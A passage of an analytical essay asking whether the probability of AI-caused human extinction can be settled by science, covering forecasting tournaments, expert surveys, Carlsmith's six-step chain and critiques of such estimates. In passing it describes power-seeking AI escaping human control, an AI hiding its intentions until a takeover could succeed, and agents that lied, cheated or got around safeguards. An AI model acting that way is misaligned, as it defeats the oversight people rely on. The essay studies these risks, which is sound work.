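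By 2025, the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term questions, which had asked how soon AI systems would reach certain scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts had given them about 25 per cent. This counts against the superforecasters' view of AI progress and weakens any argument for their low extinction figure that relies on slow progress. It is weaker evidence about extinction itself, since a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that people would keep it under control.

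### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagree by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, in April and May 2023. It reports that the concerned group, all of them experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups read each other's arguments, questioned one another and consulted outside experts, but neither changed its estimate much. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the study.

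The participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might bring them closer. To see what such a question needs, suppose that evaluators will report by 2030 whether any AI system can escape human control in tests. The worried forecaster thinks the answer will probably be yes, and the sceptic thinks it will probably be no:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Risk now |
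|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For the concerned forecaster it is (0.6 × 30) + (0.4 × 5), which is 20 per cent. The two forecasters are now about 20 points apart. The gap would shrink to 5 points if the answer was no, and grow to 29 if it was yes. An outsider who gave "yes" a 35 per cent chance, halfway between the two forecasters' estimates, would expect the answer to reduce the gap to about 13 points on average, or by about a third.

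Nobody in the study found a question that useful. One of the best, similar to the invented one, was whether an independent evaluator would report before 2030 that an AI system had highly dangerous abilities. When the researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, the average gap was 22.7 percentage points, and the expected reduction from answering this question was only 1.2 points. The participants apparently disagreed less about what AI would be able to do in the next few years than about what would follow in later decades, and evidence on that arrives slowly.

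The two groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement is about how soon a disaster could happen and how complete it would be.

The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so neither camp was randomly sampled. But this makes the participants' failure to agree more informative. They spent weeks studying the other side's arguments, so ignorance of those arguments can hardly explain it.

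### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. A catastrophe at that threshold would kill far more people than any war in history but leave billions alive.

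The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

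These figures are conditional, so an overall probability also needs weights for the scenarios. In 2025 the panel's experts gave 23 per cent to the rapid scenario and 28 per cent to the slow one, which leaves 49 per cent for progress in between. If the risk in the middle case is m per cent, the overall risk by 2100 is:

(0.23 × 10) + (0.28 × 2) + (0.49 × m)

With m somewhere between 2 and 10, the total is between 4 and 8 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because medians do not combine exactly in this way and critics have questioned whether the 2025 question measured the probability of each scenario. Still, it shows why someone quoting the panel could honestly say 2 per cent, 10 per cent or something in between.

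The panel's forecasters also disagreed about how people would react. Many thought rapid progress was dangerous because it would leave governments and companies less time to adapt. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into imposing strict controls before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so most of them expect some warning. Their estimates for a catastrophe therefore depend partly on how well they think politicians would learn from smaller accidents.

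### Arguments by steps

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems that can plan and act on their own, and some of these systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He divided the route into six steps and estimated the probability that each would happen by 2070, assuming that the previous ones had.

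| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

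Multiplying the six numbers gives 5.1 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

The method works like one branch of a reactor fault tree. It lets critics see exactly which step they disagree with. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can change the 40 per cent to 10 and leave the other figures alone, which lowers the total to 1.3 per cent. The method also makes explicit the value judgement in the last step, which is whether a future without human control would be a catastrophe.

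But a product of six numbers is very sensitive to them:

| Probability of each step | Product of six steps |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.4% |

Halving the probability of each of the six steps from 0.8 to 0.4 divides the result by 2⁶, or 64. Carlsmith's answer would have been 12 per cent if he had made each of the first five steps 10 percentage points more likely, and 1.8 per cent if he had made them 10 points less likely. Few people could say confidently whether one of these steps should be 40 or 50 per cent.

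The number of steps can also affect the answer, although in principle it should not, because a step with a probability of 0.8 can be split into two of about 0.89 without changing the product. People asked about something almost certain may write 0.9 because it feels high enough. Ten such steps multiply to 35 per cent, even if the true probability of the whole sequence is close to 1. Carlsmith covered only one route to disaster, so his figure, like the total from an incomplete fault tree, would also be too low as an estimate of the probability that AI causes a disaster by any route.

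Alex Bates reanalysed the chain in a 2022 essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He collected estimates for the steps from a few dozen people and kept the differences between them instead of settling on one number per step. A computer repeatedly drew an estimate for each step and multiplied them, which produced a range of possible risks. Most of these were small, and Bates gave 1.6 per cent as his best single figure, far below the product of the average estimates.

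An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, so that the average is 0.6. A typical combination of the 64 has three high steps and three low ones, and its product is 2.0 per cent. But the average of all 64 products is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent, the same as if the uncertainty had been ignored. The seven combinations with at least five high steps account for more than half of that average.

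Bates was therefore right that most combinations give a low risk, and his result is a useful correction for anyone who reads Carlsmith's 5 per cent as a typical case. But his headline figure comes from a kind of average that gives little weight to the few very dangerous combinations. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would usually want the ordinary average, because the money does the most good if one of the dangerous combinations is true.

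Both calculations in the example assume that errors in the six steps are independent. If a single misjudgement, such as underrating how well people cope with new dangers, affected all six, their probabilities would tend to be all high or all low together. If those were the only two possibilities, the average risk would be 27 per cent instead of 4.7. As with the two emergency pumps, a shared cause matters far more than the individual numbers, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

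### What the figures count

Two people can give very different probabilities without disagreeing if they are talking about different events. The medians below show how much the definitions vary.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
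| AI experts, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | None | 12% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | None | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | Slow progress | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |

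In the tournament, the same experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. The surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher could answer 50 per cent because of the chance that everyone will survive but live permanently under the rule of machines, while giving extinction almost no chance. Nobody can recover the figure for extinction alone from the published answers.

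People can easily lose these distinctions when they repeat the numbers. The mean answer to a version of the 2023 question limited to the next 100 years was 14.4 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, gives this figure as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk" and omits the half of the question about disempowerment.

The word "catastrophe" causes a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 participants from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The participants thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. That sounds much more alarming than the forecasts of the institute's panel. But the University of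 Queensland (2026), whose researchers took part in the study, says a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A cyberattack could therefore meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

### Judgements as inputs

The survey answers, the tournament forecasts and Carlsmith's six percentages are all subjective probabilities. Reactor engineers could take many of their failure rates from service records, but estimates of AI extinction have no equivalent basis. Researchers have evidence about some of the steps, such as how fast AI systems are improving and how they behave in tests. There is no agreed way to calculate how that evidence changes the chance that humanity loses control in 2060, so someone has to judge it.

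All three methods produce judgements rather than measurements, but each has advantages. A tournament gives people time and a reason to be careful, and it exposes them to objections. Splitting an estimate into a chain of steps makes inconsistencies easier to find. A survey includes many people who have never written about the subject, which reduces the influence of the most committed people.

The published figures are also not independent of one another, since forecasters and researchers read earlier estimates. In an extreme case, Kauk's experiment of November 2026 put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the surveyed researchers gave. These are not 241 independent opinions, because language models learn from human writing, which includes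 the surveys and articles about them. Of the models' explanations, 18 per cent referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably an average of what people have already written, shaped by how companies train the models.

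## Is the probability of AI extinction a trans-scientific question?

The published extinction probabilities are judgements, but that alone does not make the question trans-scientific. Scientists might be able to do better with what they already know, or with research of reasonable length and cost. Writers on AI risk seem not to have used Weinberg's term for this question at any length, so the argument has to be put together from his definition and from criticisms that other people have made of AI forecasts. It has five premises:

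1. Whether AI causes human extinction by a given date is a question of fact.
2. No set of past cases is similar enough to give a frequency.
3. No tested theory lets anyone calculate the probability.
4. No forecasting record shows whose judgement to trust.
5. The outcome depends on choices that particular people have not yet made.

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for premises 2 to 4 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They thought a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar cases, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They objected to using these forecasts in government policy, but not to forecasting as an academic activity.

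### Is it a question of fact?

Whether AI will have caused human extinction by 1 January 2101 is a question of fact. Some people will be alive on that date or none will, and if none are, either AI or something else will have caused their deaths. Some cases could be unclear, such as a war that began with an error in a military AI system, but that is true of most questions of fact.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into premises and conclusions, reconstructs the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that warnings about AI are unfounded. He holds that they lack testable hypotheses or predictive models, and that claims without these are closer to religion than to science.

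Weinberg would have agreed that scientists cannot settle the matter, but Andreessen's conclusion does not follow. Nobody can now test the claim that AI will *not* wipe out humanity this century either, so if the lack of a test made the warning unfounded, it would make the reassurance unfounded too. A prediction with a date can also be refuted, as a prediction of extinction by 2040 would be if people were alive in 2041, although if it came true, nobody could record that. Andreessen's complaint is stronger against predictions without a date, which continued human survival cannot refute.

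He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI system that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. If this were a real contradiction, the probability would be zero, and we could answer the question by logic. But a capable army can carry out a badly worded order, because skill in pursuing an aim does not guarantee that the aim is sensible.

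Some critics of the warnings accept that the question is open. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They concluded that people cannot prove or disprove the futures these claims describe and can only judge how plausible they are.

Even if there is a fact about whether AI will cause human extinction, there may be no fact about how probable it is. Scientists could in principle measure the core-melt rate of existing reactors, because there are many reactors. Humanity will go through this century only once, so there is no frequency to measure. People who think of probability only as frequency would say that the extinction probability has no true value, and people who think of it as degree of belief would say that everyone has their own. It is still a factual question whether the evidence would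 lead careful people with different starting opinions to similar figures. On either view, AI extinction fits Weinberg's later definition of trans-science in *Science and Its Limits*, because its probability is highly uncertain.

Premise 1 is safe to accept when the date and endpoint are clear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that an extinction probability needs a clear date and endpoint to be informative. The premise is less safe for "existential catastrophe" because people use that term both to describe an outcome and to judge it, as *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a post on the research literature, points out.

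### Are there past cases to count?

Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how well the past predicts them. Coin tosses are at one end, followed by car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it counts. Political events are further along. No country had left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

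People have proposed estimating the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main uncertain questions are whether anyone will build machines far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of them, and that these cases don't help us answer either question.

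Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating chances from few cases, gives something that has happened in none of n cases a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. An analyst who compares AI with 10 technologies that transformed society gets an 8 per cent chance of extinction. Comparing it with 50 major inventions gives 2 per cent, and comparing it with 10,000 new products gives 0.01 per cent. None of these things caused human extinction, so the result depends entirely on how many of them the analyst considers similar to AI. The list also could not include a technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

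Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI differs from other cases only in degree, since there is never a single correct reference class. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, gives this point more weight and notes that many of the most serious risks lack a clear reference class. She cites James Acton, who writes on nuclear weapons and thought that forecasting their use today was about as hard as predicting the 2024 American election using only the elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. Acton still thought people should try, partly because it makes them ask how a particular event would change the odds.

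Hickman is right that AI extinction is not the only risk that lacks a good reference class. But nuclear weapons have at least been used in one war, and there have been several close calls since. Premise 2 also requires only that comparisons leave the probability very uncertain, not that they be worthless. Estimates that range from 0.01 to 8 per cent do leave it very uncertain.

### Could a theory supply the figure?

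People can sometimes calculate the chance of an event that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts too large and rare to have been seen. They also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

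Suppose that impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact with a million times the energy would then happen about once in 8⁶, or 260,000, years. If the true ratio were seven or nine, the interval would be about 120,000 or 530,000 years. So a moderate error in the ratio changes the estimate by about a factor of two, and geologists can check the estimate by looking for craters.

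The method works because small and large impacts have the same cause, which is rocks moving under gravity. There is no reason to expect the same of AI accidents. An AI system that takes over a country would need abilities and opportunities that a chatbot giving bad medical advice does not have, so counting cases of bad advice would not reveal how often takeovers would happen.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that no standard method exists for calculating the risk. Some researchers have tried to estimate when machines will match people by assuming that the machines will need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate. Even a correct date for when machines will match people would not show whether people could keep control of them afterwards.

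Carlsmith's six-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also relies on judgment. He offers the numbers as his current best guesses, mainly because they communicate his views better than vague phrases and make disagreement more productive. He says he has only "hazily" allowed for the broader considerations that count against such arguments, and nobody has tested the probabilities he multiplies. As Ord and colleagues showed with colliders, a figure from any model also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can provide that chance, so some guessing always remains.

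This premise could become false. Reactor engineers could not calculate accident rates until they had built fault trees and collected failure data. Similarly, somebody might develop a theory of how AI systems acquire aims and test it on systems too weak to be dangerous. The theory would still have to work for much stronger systems, and nobody could safely test that in advance.

### Can a track record show whom to trust?

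People may have reason to believe an estimate that a forecaster cannot explain if the forecaster has usually been right. In their first objection, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not make the announcement credible, because the two subjects have so little in common. They think a good record in other subjects likewise does not make a forecast of AI extinction credible.

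They also argue that track records cannot expose people who exaggerate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The accurate one always reports it, and the cautious one does too, except that it never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, how many questions would it take before the accurate forecaster had a 95 per cent chance of being ahead?

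Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. The two forecasters differ on only 1 question in 100, and only slightly there. If e is the cautious forecaster's minimum of 0.01, the accurate one's average advantage per question is e²/4, or 0.000025. If they answer different questions, each score has a variance of about 1/4, mostly from luck. Setting the advantage equal to z standard deviations of the difference between their average scores gives:

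N = 8z²/e⁴ ≈ 2.2 billion questions each

Here z is 1.645, as in the mouse calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor put N on the order of a hundred million, but they worked out only that N grows in proportion to 1/e⁴ and left out the constants. With the constants included, their own assumptions give an N about 20 times larger.

But a sensible tester would give both forecasters the same questions. Their scores would then be identical on 99 questions in 100, so most of the luck would cancel. The variance of the difference would fall to about e²/4, and:

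N = z² × (e²/4) / (e²/4)² = 4z²/e² ≈ 108,000 questions

This approximation is rough because only five or six of the rare events would happen in 108,000 questions, and a more exact count gives about 140,000. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate is on the order of a trillion, and the same change reduces it to about 80,000.

Even 140,000 questions is impractical, but the tester would need only about 1,400 if they were all about the rare events, where the two forecasters differ. A larger exaggeration would take fewer questions to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 per cent were correct, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this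 kind of bias "empirically undetectable".

The aliens example is more convincing. A forecaster who has done well on 300 floods, coups and bankruptcies has shown good judgement about rare events in general. But nobody has 300 cases like AI extinction, so this track record cannot show whether the forecaster overestimates or underestimates that danger.

Waiting would not help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The first would give ten years without extinction a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, and the second 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0 per cent. If those ten years passed safely, the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one estimate over the other, would be 99.0/90.4, or about 1.09. Someone who had thought both estimates equally likely would then give the lower one a 52 per cent chance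 of being right. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 330 years without extinction.

As a substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the people who did this best gave much lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. People who understand the other side's arguments may find the danger less likely. But the pattern could also arise even if the high estimates were right, because most participants gave low figures, and anyone with a high figure who assumed that others agreed would have predicted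 them badly.

Researchers also disagree about which way scoring pushes forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so forecasters have a reason to aim high. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues instead that current scoring methods penalise people too little for ignoring extreme events. These views can both be right, because the penalty is severe but applies only if the event occurs, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

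Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the higher end. They specify in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the average. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent. The middle value is 0.1 per cent, but the average is 3.4 per cent. The forecaster should be willing to bet at that average, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

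Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion of selection bias is harder to dismiss. People may become AI researchers because they expect AI to change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions must justify their figures. That is a view about policy, and it does not show that the forecasts are too high.

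Hickman thinks track records are still worth keeping, because someone constantly surprised by AI progress is a poor guide to future progress. This is a fair reply about the speed of progress, but not about whether people would keep control of AI, because nobody has a track record of predicting that.

### How much depends on particular people?

Premises 2 to 4 describe what scientists lack now. Premise 5 gives a reason to think they will continue to lack some of it. As with Khrushchev in Weinberg's example, the outcome may depend on a few people, such as the company heads who decide what to build and the political leaders who could stop them.

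Forecasters often make their estimates conditional on such choices. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To turn this into an overall probability, someone would have to estimate how likely governments and companies are to act.

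Suppose scientists knew that the risk of extinction was 30 per cent if companies kept racing and 2 per cent if governments enforced a pause. The overall risk would be 7.6 per cent if the chance of a continued race was 20 per cent, and 24.4 per cent if that chance was 80 per cent. Even with perfect technical science, the estimate would vary threefold depending on a guess about politics. Publishing the estimate could also change the risk. If a forecast of 24 per cent frightened governments into enforcing a pause, the risk would fall to 2 per cent.

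A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that it is hard to define what the risk from AI would be if nobody prepared. People need this baseline to decide whether to prepare for a danger. If they were sure of deflecting every asteroid, for example, the actual risk would be close to zero, but they would still need to look for asteroids. With AI, companies try to make their products do what users want, so some of the work on safety is also ordinary product development. And if people did nothing at all, there would be no AI and no risk. People could still compare the risk under one specified policy with the risk under another, so the reader went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach was useless for AI. But a single figure with no stated policy is hard to interpret.

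Future knowledge is unpredictable for a similar reason. Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that to predict a new technology in detail, people would already have to know most of what they need to develop it. Whether AI remains under control may likewise depend on somebody inventing a reliable method of controlling it, and anyone who could describe that method now would already have invented it. He also quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says that people are the greatest uncertainty in climate change because, unlike air molecules, they obey no known laws.

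One objection to this premise is that individual choices might not matter much. If competition is strong enough, another company will build whatever the first one declines to build, just as a shop that refuses to sell cigarettes barely affects how many people smoke. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and predicts that if vastly superhuman AI is built with present knowledge, everyone will die, whoever builds it. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible would also say the outcome does not depend on who runs the AI companies.

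So premise 5 matters most to people whose estimates lie between these extremes. But each extreme depends on a theory of what AI will be able to do or how it will behave, and according to premise 3, nobody has tested such a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave open the large choice of whether to build the machine at all.

### Do the objections leave any use for numbers?

Hickman mainly replies that people cannot avoid forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. These are also claims about probability, but they are harder to check because they lack numbers.

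Hickman gives the example of two people, one who puts the extinction risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 per cent. The first thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives the attack an 80 per cent chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2 per cent. Hickman uses this difference to show what each of them expects.

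The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance that the risk will rise to one in a thousand contributes at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the risk today, which is 10 times the stated total of one in a million. Hickman does not mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that a cyberattack would make them "more concerned".

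She also describes how Metaculus forecast the Russian invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers and officials disagreed, the website's combined forecast rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that people can usefully forecast an event with no close precedent, but these forecasters received new information every day and learned the outcome within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They say the figures for AI extinction lack support, and the Ukrainian case does not show otherwise.

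Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody knows how large the risk is, they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Englander was willing to accept their advice to choose policies that would help even if the risk was negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk was high. He did not conclude that governments should restrict AI.

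Englander's objection is correct, and it applies to both camps. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the lack of consensus shows that the field is immature and is no evidence that things are fine. That is true, but the lack of consensus is no evidence of disaster either. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent precautions. Critics could object that the 1 per cent figure is also unsupported. The argument is stronger if it requires only that nobody can show the chance to be lower. Whether that is enough to justify burdensome precautions depends on values.

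### Could science catch up?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who is worried about extinction from AI, defended part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position in 2026. She compared science to a court, which ignores some good evidence because its rules have to work even when people are biased or dishonest. As a result, scientists often reach the truth long after some individuals have. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and Cotra thinks it took about 80 years for anything like a consensus to form. She accepts that the arguments about superintelligence are speculative, but says that "speculative" should not mean "obviously wrong".

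She thinks the usual pace could be fatal with AI. One of her examples is a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study tools from later that year, the trial broke down because some developers dropped out or changed what they worked on. They did not want to be assigned to do their normal tasks without AI.

Cotra still believes that scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough to support serious technical standards in time, though on weaker evidence than they have for climate change or smoking. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or let them run on the internet without supervision. People have now done both, and researchers have thousands of public examples of agents that lied, cheated or got around safeguards to finish a task.

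This is compatible with the five premises, because people can agree on standards without agreeing on an extinction probability. Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they give separate projections for different levels of emissions because they cannot predict how much people will emit. If Cotra is right, premise 3 may weaken for parts of the question, but premise 5 would remain.

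### How the question compares with Weinberg's examples

| Question | What would answer it directly | How evidence accumulates | Range of expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 150 millirem | About 8 billion mice | Studies of people who received larger doses | Small harm, none, or a small benefit |
| Rate of catastrophic reactor accidents | 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years | About 400 reactor-years each year | All agree that the rate is very low |
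| What Khrushchev would do | Only the event itself | Knowledge of one man | Not measured |
| Whether AI causes extinction by 2100 | Only the event itself | One year of survival each year, and tests of AI systems | Below 0.1 to above 50 per cent |

Experience can reduce uncertainty about reactor accidents much faster than it can about AI extinction. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg noted that reactors of the main type had run for about 1,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. If the average rate had been one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been only 22 per cent. He concluded that time "annihilates uncertainty" about how often accidents happen. That evidence took less than a decade to collect because hundreds of reactors were running at once. There is only one humanity, so collecting the same evidence about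 a yearly extinction risk of one in 1,000 would take 1,500 years.

The range of opinion also matters for decisions. In the 1970s, estimates of how often a reactor would fail to shut down differed by a factor of 10,000 or more, compared with a factor of 500 between the AI estimates of 0.1 and 50 per cent. But the reactor estimates were all at or below about one in 1,000 per reactor-year, so an official willing to accept that rate did not need to know which expert was right. If an official is willing to accept an AI risk anywhere between 0.1 and 50 per cent, some experts will put the danger above that level and others below it.

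A large risk should be easier to detect than a small one, though. Ten safe years are only 1.09 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as they are if it is 1 per cent, but they are 2.8 times as likely as they would be at 10 per cent, and 9.2 times as likely as at 20 per cent. A similar test could apply to Williams's reported forecast. If three years passed without regulation or a slowdown, the chance that they would be safe is only 30 per cent if he is right, and almost 100 per cent if the risk is negligible. Three such safe years would therefore favour the view that the risk is negligible by about 3.3 to 1. A dangerous technology might also cause smaller disasters first, which people could count.

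This advantage has limits. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but most people who fear extinction expect it from machines that nobody has built yet. Safe years before those machines exist are little evidence against their view. Williams's forecast applies only if governments don't impose a slowdown, so if they do, nobody will learn whether he was right. And an AI system capable of taking over might avoid causing trouble until it was likely to succeed, so the smaller disasters might not come first.

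The variability sense fits best of Weinberg's three, because extinction would be a single event that depends on what particular people do. The practical sense fits some parts of the question, such as how an AI system would behave in every situation it might meet, because finding out would take too many tests. It fits the whole question less well, because an experiment on eight billion mice is only too expensive, while a thousand copies of the Earth on which to observe how often extinction happens are impossible on any budget. In the terms of Brooks's letter, a theory of AI behaviour may be something science does not have yet, but people can never have an observed frequency of human extinction.

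The value sense applies to wider terms such as "existential catastrophe", but not to the question of whether AI will cause extinction. Values can still affect how experts judge that question. *Science and Its Limits* observes that scientists' values influence their judgements most near the boundary with trans-science. In Weinberg's example, Soviet and American scientists disagreed about whether a missile defence would work but agreed on the cross section of uranium-235, which measures how readily its nuclei react with neutrons.

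## Which parts of the question can science answer?

Nobody can measure the probability of AI extinction directly, but researchers can study some of the steps that might lead there. One way to divide up the question is into five links, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. **Capability.** An AI system is able to do something that could start a disaster.
2. **Tendency.** The system tries to do it, or a person tries to use the system for it.
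3. **Access.** The system or the person has the necessary tools, materials and connections.
4. **Safeguards.** The measures meant to prevent the disaster fail.
5. **Spread.** The harm grows into a catastrophe instead of staying limited.

For any one route to disaster, the overall probability is the product of the five:

P(disaster by this route) = P(capability) × P(tendency) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(spread)

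Weinberg's working criterion can be applied to each link separately. Could a feasible study settle it before somebody has to decide?

### What AI systems can do

Capability is the easiest part of the question to test, because researchers can give a system a task and see whether it succeeds. It is harder to find out whether a system that succeeds in a test would also succeed in the real world.

In biology, for example, AI models outperform experts on some written tests about laboratory procedures, so governments and AI companies worry that the models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work by hand. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the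 internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

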